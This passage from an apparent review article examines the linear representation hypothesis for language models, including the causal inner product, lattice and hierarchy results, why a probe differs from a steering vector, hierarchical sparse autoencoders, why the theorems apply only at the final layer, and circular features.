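| ARC-Challenge | 7B, 13B and 70B, base | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| RACE | 7B, base | 45.9 | 49.9 |

Nguyen and Leng left out the two larger models on RACE because they could not reproduce the published PCA scores. Most of the gains are small. The largest, from 62.5 to 71.5, came from the 70B model on OpenBookQA.

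They also repeated Park's steering test at the last layer, using 15 contexts that "king" should complete. SAND's gender direction raised the odds of "queen", and its capitalisation direction raised the odds of "King". The PCA directions lowered both. Since the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, flipping it might fix both failures.

None of these comparisons tests the causal inner product. SAND's directions were also very close to the plain average of the differences, a common method that the accuracy tables omit. Another drawback of the relaxed definition is that a unit vector in the canonical space can change separable concepts, which Park's definition of a steering direction rules out.

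### Concepts as intersections of half-spaces

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) keeps the shared space, in which word and context vectors are compared using an ordinary dot product, but replaces Park's account of categories. Park and colleagues describe "bird" by the words that fall under it, whereas Xiong describes it by attributes, such as having feathers and laying eggs. Xiong's account uses formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that starts from a table of objects and their attributes.

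Each attribute m has a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m, and an object with vector v has the attribute if v · d_m ≥ τ_m. Objects with the attribute lie in a half-space, on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where several half-spaces overlap, so adding attributes makes it narrower. The *meet* of two concepts has all the attributes of both, and their *join* is the narrowest concept that covers both. The concepts form a lattice, an ordering in which any two have a meet and a join.

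Xiong proves that thresholded directions always produce such a lattice. The proof reduces the claim to a standard theorem, which holds for any table of yes-or-no entries, including a random one. Experiments are still needed to test whether the model's table and ordering are the right ones.

To test this, Xiong took animals, plants, foods, events and cognition from WordNet, and had GPT-4o list attributes for each domain and label every object. The animal set has 7,342 objects and 100 attributes. An object's vector is the model's last hidden state, averaged over the tokens of its name and then over its synonyms. Linear discriminant analysis supplies the direction for each attribute,

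d_m = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average vectors of objects with and without the attribute, Σ₊ and Σ₋ are their covariances, and λ is a small constant. The threshold lies halfway between the two groups' average projections.

Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, these directions recovered the attribute labels with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 69.7 and 83.2. A baseline using averages scored between 50.1 and 68.4, and random directions scored about 45 to 50. Scores were higher for physical domains than for abstract ones.

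For the hierarchy, Xiong lists a concept's average projections on all the attributes, scales this profile π to length one, and scores how far A falls under B:

Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)), with φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) and σ the logistic function.

The score is high when A has the attributes that are prominent in B. It predicted WordNet's hierarchy best for animals in LLaMA-3.1-8B, with an F1 score of 77.1 against 66.7 for the averaging baseline. It beat that baseline in 14 of 15 combinations of model and domain, all except plants in Mistral-7B, where it scored 57.1 against 60.5.

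The results for meets and joins are harder to interpret. The meet of "dog" and "wolf" should have every attribute of either, so its profile should take the larger of the two values for each attribute. Xiong's formula takes the smaller value for the meet and the larger for the join, which reverses the definitions. The examples are also doubtful, because the top results for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" include "pony", "mare" and "foal", none of which is a zebra.

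Xiong doesn't describe a whitening step in the experiments, and adding one would hardly change the attribute test, because discriminant analysis gives the same projections after any invertible linear change of coordinates, apart from the effects of λ and covariance smoothing. The scores are evidence that linear probes can detect attributes in these vectors, but they do not depend on Park's choice of inner product. Xiong also suggests steering a model towards a meet or a join, which would mean using the attribute probes' directions as steering vectors.

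### Why a probe is not a steering vector

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe and a steering vector shouldn't be compared directly, because they respond differently to a change of coordinates, even though software stores both as lists of d numbers. A probe w gives a reading wᵀh of an internal vector h, while a steering vector v is a displacement from h to h + v. If h becomes Bh, then v must become Bv to describe the same displacement, while w must become B⁻ᵀw to give the same reading. Similarly, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies a distance by 100 but divides a price per unit of length by 100.

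Their Proposition 3.2 states that, in two or more dimensions, no rule that holds in all coordinate systems turns probes into non-zero displacements. The proof looks at coordinate changes that leave the probe alone. In two dimensions, let w read off the first coordinate. The change

(x₁, x₂) → (x₁, kx₁ + cx₂), with c ≠ 0,

does not affect this reading, so it must not affect the displacement that the rule assigns to w either. But if that displacement has a non-zero first coordinate, altering k moves it, and if only its second coordinate is non-zero, altering c rescales it. Only the zero vector stays put every time.

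An inner product supplies the missing information for converting a probe's weights w into a direction v. With a fixed matrix G, the rule v = Gw holds only under coordinate changes that preserve the inner product, such as rotations. Uniform rescaling is also harmless if only the direction of v matters. Comparing a probe with a steering vector by cosine therefore assumes less than adding the probe's weights to a model's internal state, where length also matters.

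Park's conversion λ̄_W = Mγ̄_W is of this kind, since the difference between two word vectors acts as a probe on the context. Because M = Cov(γ)⁻¹ changes with the word vectors, the conversion holds under every invertible change of coordinates, not just rotations. This is consistent with the proposition, which covers only rules that depend on the probe alone.

Yao and colleagues want researchers to state which coordinate changes should not affect their claims. They cite Park's work to answer the objection that this proposal only relabels familiar assumptions. Because Park and colleagues specified the inner product that links measurement to intervention, critics could dispute what orthogonality under it shows, and the disagreement became a precise question about "which inner product supports the orthogonality predicate". This describes the argument over whitening well, but not the one over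 nested word lists, which is about how researchers estimate the vectors, something Yao and colleagues also want them to state.

### Can the three senses be unified without it?

Lee and colleagues argue in an appendix to their survey that the subspace, measurement and intervention senses can be unified at any layer, without Park's restriction to the last one. Let v be the difference between the internal vectors for "queen" and "king". Adding v turns one into the other, which covers intervention. For measurement, they define the reading of a feature as hᵀv. Adding αv then changes the reading to

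(h + αv)ᵀv = hᵀv + α‖v‖²,

so the intervention raises the measured value in proportion to α.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes the Euclidean inner product. It uses the same vector v as a displacement and then as a probe, and hᵀv and ‖v‖² are the Euclidean product and squared length. If the coordinates change from h to Bh, the reading becomes hᵀBᵀBv, which equals the old one for all vectors only if B is a rotation or reflection. Any other inner product hᵀGv would work equally well, because adding αv to h raises it by αvᵀGv, which is also positive. The derivation therefore depends on an unstated choice of inner product, the choice that Park and colleagues discuss.

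It also holds for every non-zero v, including a random one, so it cannot show that the reading tracks gender or that the model's output changes. Nor does it protect other concepts. Suppose that changing the gender moves the internal vector by (1, 0) and changing the language moves it by (1, 1). The reading for gender is then the first coordinate, which rises by 1 when only the language changes. The probe (1, −1) responds to gender and ignores language. To obtain it from the gender displacement, one needs an inner product that makes the two displacements orthogonal, such as the one with

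G = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], for which G(1, 0)ᵀ = (1, −1)ᵀ.

This is the job that the causal inner product does at the last layer.

In some parts of a model, the choice of the Euclidean inner product is arbitrary even after training. Attention layers compare "query" and "key" vectors by their dot product. Yao and colleagues point out that multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by Λ⁻ᵀ changes the angles between keys but not the model's output. This does not affect the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer and that most probing studies use, so the Euclidean product is easier to defend there.

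Lee and colleagues are right that measurement and intervention can be defined at any layer, but middle layers have no word vectors of their own from which to compute Cov(γ), so their inner product must be based on something else. One candidate is the covariance Σ of the internal vectors. Discriminant analysis with a common covariance gives the probe w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). Multiplying w by Σ gives the difference in means, a standard steering vector, and this holds in any coordinate system. Whether steering with this vector leaves separable concepts unchanged is an empirical question, as it was for Park's product at the last layer.

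## What steering, probing and sparse autoencoder papers cite the work for

Some papers on steering, probing and sparse autoencoders cite Park and colleagues only as a reference for the linear representation hypothesis. Others cite them to justify a linear method, and still others work with their definitions, inner product or hierarchy result.

Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar in December 2025 and counted 11 new papers with the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. These figures do not measure Park's influence, because they count papers that use the phrase, not papers that cite Park's work. Lee and colleagues credit the rise to Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. The 2022 version does not use counterfactual pairs or a special inner product.

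Lee and colleagues also sort a sample of these papers by how they treat the hypothesis. The largest group, with 38 papers, assumes it to justify a linear method. Eleven papers report supporting evidence, six report counterexamples, and four analyze the hypothesis theoretically. Both of Park's 2024 papers are listed as supporting evidence and as theoretical analyses.

### The hypothesis as background

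In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) cites both papers as examples of work that ties meanings to directions. Zhou gives a model a list of facts, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear.", and records how its internal state changes when the question switches from Alice to Bob. Averaging this change over many lists gives a steering vector. In new lists of four facts, these vectors redirected the model to the intended fact in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B, while random vectors almost never did. The vectors encode the order of the facts, not word meanings, and the experiment does not depend on Park's definitions.

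Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, credit Park's first paper with the most explicit account of the linear view, but they object to treating features as independent. They used antonym pairs to build 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in the middle layers of Llama models. If the axes were orthogonal and equally long, any three directions would explain at most 9% of their variance. The top three principal components explained more than 45% in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Steering a word along one axis also shifted the model's ratings on other axes, and the cosine between two axes predicted the size of the shift.

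The overlap between beauty and softness does not clearly contradict Park's orthogonality, even though the two are causally separable (something can be beautiful and hard). Kozlowski and Boutyline measured Euclidean cosines in middle layers, and their averaged antonym vectors can include anything that correlates with beauty, while Park's definition of a steering direction excludes such correlates. Their experiment shows that a direction estimated from contrasting examples may not meet that definition. They also write that the hierarchy paper ignores meaningful alignment between related features, but that paper found that sibling categories such as "bird" and "mammal" have similar vectors.

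Forum posts also use the first paper as background. *Inside the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents it to newcomers as a foundational paper. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the LessWrong post that started the dispute over orthogonality, recaps the first paper's softmax model and whitening step before turning to the hierarchy paper.

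### Justifying steering

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites Park's first paper, along with several others, for the hypothesis, which it calls the basis for steering vectors. It adds that steering often works even when a model only partly satisfies the hypothesis.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites only Park's paper for the claim that hidden states represent concepts as approximately linear directions. It then warns about superposition, in which a model stores many features in overlapping directions. A steering vector estimated from a limited set of examples may therefore include other features that happen to occur alongside the target. Park's paper supports the general motivation for steering but does not show that a vector estimated this way isolates one concept.

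*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) takes more from the theory. It treats causal separability and the causal inner product as part of the hypothesis, and describes an ideal case in which steering is "lossless and safe" because orthogonal directions do not interfere. This promises more than Park's theorem does, even when every assumption holds. Suppose that "Long live the" has only five possible continuations, and that steering towards female words multiplies the odds of "queen" over "king" and of "reine" over "roi" by eight:

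| Next word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| king | 40% | 20% |
| queen | 10% | 40% |
| roi | 16% | 8% |
| reine | 4% | 16% |
| people | 30% | 15% |

The odds of "roi" over "king" stay at 0.4, as the theorem guarantees. But the total probability of a French word rises from 20% to 24%, and the probability of "people" halves. Park and colleagues developed dual steering in 2026 to limit such side effects.

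### Using the definitions and the inner product

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies Park's method to pairs of languages, estimating directions from counterfactual word pairs, then adding them and recording how the word scores change. It also compares language families in the whitened space. The study uses only the embedding and unembedding vectors, the vectors that Park's theorems describe.

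*Concepts Whisper* (2026) uses the causal inner product to study transformer activations, where a few directions account for most of the variance. It suggests that whitening helps because concepts lie in directions with low variance. For example, if the variances along two coordinates are 100 and 1, the vector (10, 1) has a squared Euclidean length of 100 + 1. The second coordinate contributes only about 1% of that, so a concept there would be hard to detect. The causal inner product divides each squared coordinate by its variance, which gives 1 + 1, so both coordinates count equally.

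### Hierarchical sparse autoencoders

Muchane and colleagues, whose group includes Park and Veitch, based the design of their hierarchical SAE on the hierarchy paper. A top-level SAE selects the 32 entries that respond most strongly to an internal vector x. Each selected entry j contributes its direction d_j with strength z_j, plus a correction from its own small SAE:

x̂ = Σ [z_j d_j + U_j SAE_j(V_j x)], with the sum over the selected entries.

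The matrix V_j projects x into a space of four or eight dimensions, and U_j maps the result back. The small SAE has 16 or 64 sub-entries but uses only one at a time, because Park's theory represents a value such as "corgi" as one corner of a polytope.

Park's first paper inspired a penalty that Muchane and colleagues added to their SAE's training objective. An SAE's encoder reads features from x, much as a probe does, and its decoder writes them back, much as a steering vector does. The penalty pushes the product of one entry's encoder vector and another entry's decoder vector towards zero, like the condition λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z = 0 for separable concepts. It reduced the number of entries that never activate, but Muchane and colleagues are unsure whether it makes the features easier to combine.

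Muchane and colleagues trained the network on a billion vectors from layer 20 of 26 in Gemma 2-2B. The version with 64 sub-entries reconstructed these vectors about as well as a standard SAE that needed four times the compute. It also showed less absorption, in which a general feature wrongly fails to activate because a more specific one activates in its place. They also translated English passages and compared the eight most active features at the end of each version. The English and French versions shared 3.8 of the eight on average, compared with 3.1 for a standard SAE.

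These results are stronger evidence for the architecture than for the geometry. The design does not require the correction to be orthogonal to the parent's direction, and it measures reconstruction error by Euclidean distance. In smaller tests on word vectors, Muchane and colleagues found that a different error measure could make the features much easier to interpret. Their evidence that the hierarchy is meaningful is mostly examples, such as a "marriage" entry with sub-entries for divorce and engagement.

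*Digging Deeper* (2026) adapts this design to learn hierarchies with several levels. It keeps the rule that a sub-entry needs an active parent, but allows more than one sub-entry per parent. Its link to Park's geometry is indirect, through the work of Muchane and colleagues.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses the hierarchy result to define conditional orthogonality, which requires directions at different levels of a hierarchy to be orthogonal but allows those at the same level to overlap. The paper describes this as a paraphrase of Park's definition, but the two conditions differ. In Park's theory, "animal" is orthogonal to the step from "animal" to "mammal", not to "mammal" itself, so the conditions agree within a branch only if the dictionary stores "mammal" as that step. Conditional orthogonality also applies to concepts in unrelated branches, which Park's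 hierarchical orthogonality does not cover.

Their MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that explains a vector one direction at a time. It picks the dictionary direction D that best matches what remains of the vector, r, and subtracts its contribution. If D has length one, the new remainder is r − (Dᵀr)D, and its product with D is

Dᵀr − (Dᵀr)DᵀD = 0.

This holds for any D, so the remainder's orthogonality is not evidence of whether the features form a hierarchy. Costa and colleagues tested the method on 20 artificial concepts, three of which had three children each. MP-SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the similarities between siblings, unless those similarities were very strong. The other SAEs they tried lost one or the other. But the artificial data satisfied conditional orthogonality by design. The main tests on trained models used vision and vision-language models, where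 MP-SAE reconstructed vectors more accurately than other SAEs with the same number of active features.

Costa and colleagues cite Park's hierarchy result as evidence of structure outside the linear representation hypothesis, whereas Lee and colleagues list it as evidence for the hypothesis. The disagreement comes from how the hypothesis is defined. Costa and colleagues follow Elhage and require all feature directions to be nearly orthogonal, but the directions for parent and child concepts need not be. Park and colleagues derive their result from a definition of linear representation without this requirement.

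Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues compared both designs with four other SAEs on image data in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026). A child feature should be more specific than its parent, so they checked whether the images that activate the child resemble one another more closely than those that activate the parent. In Muchane's design, this was true of almost no pairs, compared with about half expected by chance. Child features did activate together with their parents, but the architecture guarantees that.

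Grandien and colleagues could not build a hierarchy from MP-SAE features for one image encoder, and for another they found only a single parent with its children. Their method links features that activate together, and MP-SAE makes similar features less likely to do so, so the test partly reflects how they built the graph. When they linked features by similarity instead, they got a graph, but its hierarchy had no clear meaning. Even a standard SAE produced more sensible groups. The data were images, so these results do not show that Muchane's design fails on text.

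### Why the theorems stop at the final layer

Muchane, Zhou, and Kozlowski and Boutyline all worked on intermediate layers, which Park's theorems do not cover. Park and colleagues state this limit in the first paper and say that extending the causal inner product to those layers' activations is future work.

The theorems rely on the fact that a word's score is the product λᵀγ, which is true only just before the output. Let h be the vector at an earlier layer, and let F stand for the remaining layers, so that λ = F(h). If v is small, adding it to h changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by approximately

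vᵀJ(h)ᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)),

where the matrix J(h) contains the derivatives of F at h. At the final layer, J is the identity and Park's formula returns. Earlier on, J varies with the context, so a vector that raises the odds of "queen" in one sentence may not do so in another. A single steering direction can still work if J(h)ᵀγ̄_W points roughly the same way in most contexts, but that is an empirical matter.

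Nguyen and Leng apply Park's whitening to a difference δ between two internal vectors. The length of the result is the root-mean-square change that δ would cause in the word scores, measured relative to their average. This describes an effect on the output only if the model multiplies δ directly by the word vectors, as it does at the final layer, so the whitening loses this meaning at earlier layers.

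Linear structure is often clearest in a model's middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a 28-layer model in which probing and steering for traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. The choice of feature can matter as much as the choice of layer. In a model trained on the board game Othello, which they also cite, probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my" and "your" pieces reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

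Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers should not cite a theorem about the final layer to justify a method used at another layer. If the hypothesis fails at that layer, the justification for using a linear method is weaker, but the experimental results still stand; Zhou's steering vectors, for example, work regardless of what Park proved.

### A definition that names the layer

To make such claims testable, Lee and colleagues propose that each one name a model M, a location l such as a layer, a feature f and a distribution of inputs D. They also separate the formation of a representation from its use. A feature is linearly represented if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

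E[ℓ_f(W·emb(x) + b, y_f(x))] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D.

Here emb(x) is the model's vector at l, y_f(x) is the correct value of the feature, ℓ_f measures the error, and ε is the largest error allowed. If ℓ_f counts mistakes and ε is 0.05, a linear probe must be right at least 95% of the time. The model uses the representation if changing it produces the corresponding change in the output.

Two of Park's experiments fit this scheme well. The probe that separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages concerns formation, and steering from "king" to "queen" concerns use. Both experiments used the final layer of LLaMA-2-7B, but with different features and texts. Neither result necessarily applies to, for example, gender bias in sentences about nurses, which other researchers have also studied as a "gender" feature.

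The definition also needs a safeguard for when D contains only a few inputs, because formation is then too easy to satisfy. A linear function can almost always assign any seven values, even random ones, to seven vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lee and colleagues' review of earlier probing research describes control tasks, which check how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels, but their definition does not require these tasks.

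These papers leave two questions open. The first is why some combinations of model, layer, feature and data give linear representations and others do not. Frequency in the training text may be part of the answer, since researchers found linear relations for common pairings such as country and capital but not for rarer ones such as company and chief executive. The second is why linear structure tends to be clearer in middle layers even though the theory concerns the final layer.

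Part of that second puzzle may come from comparing different kinds of features. Park's concepts are contrasts between possible next words, whereas much of the work on middle layers concerns properties of a whole passage, such as sentiment. The final layer needs to keep such a property only as far as it affects the next word, and Park's theorems do not imply that the property will be easiest to detect there.

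### Circles and other curved features

Some features do not lie along a single direction. Researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that a small recurrent network stores token positions in concentric layers. These findings refute the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, but not the weak version, that they represent some features this way. Lee and colleagues, who take this distinction from a 2024 Alignment Forum post by Lewis Smith, consider the weak version almost impossible to falsify, because its defenders can always treat a counterexample as a feature the hypothesis doesn't cover.

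"Next day" cannot have a linear representation under Park's definition, which would require each step from one day to the next to be a positive multiple of the same non-zero direction. Such steps could not add up to zero, as the seven steps from Monday back to Monday must. This does not affect Park's theorems, which describe what follows if a concept has a linear representation.

A circle is also compatible with the polytopes in the hierarchy paper. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue that the months form a circle because how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the time between them. In their model, the coordinates of the twelve month vectors are sine and cosine waves of increasing frequency. The slowest pair places the months on a circle, and the faster waves move them out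 of its plane. If the link between two months weakens exponentially with the time between them, every wave has a non-zero amplitude, so with enough dimensions the twelve points form a simplex that looks like a circle in a two-dimensional plot. Park and colleagues predict a simplex for any category whose values a model can combine in any proportions.

Curved features can also be linearly readable. A linear probe can exactly recover the sine and cosine of a month's position on a flat circle of months, but not the month's number, which drops from 12 to 1 between December and January. Whether the circle meets Lee and colleagues' definition therefore depends on how a researcher specifies the feature.
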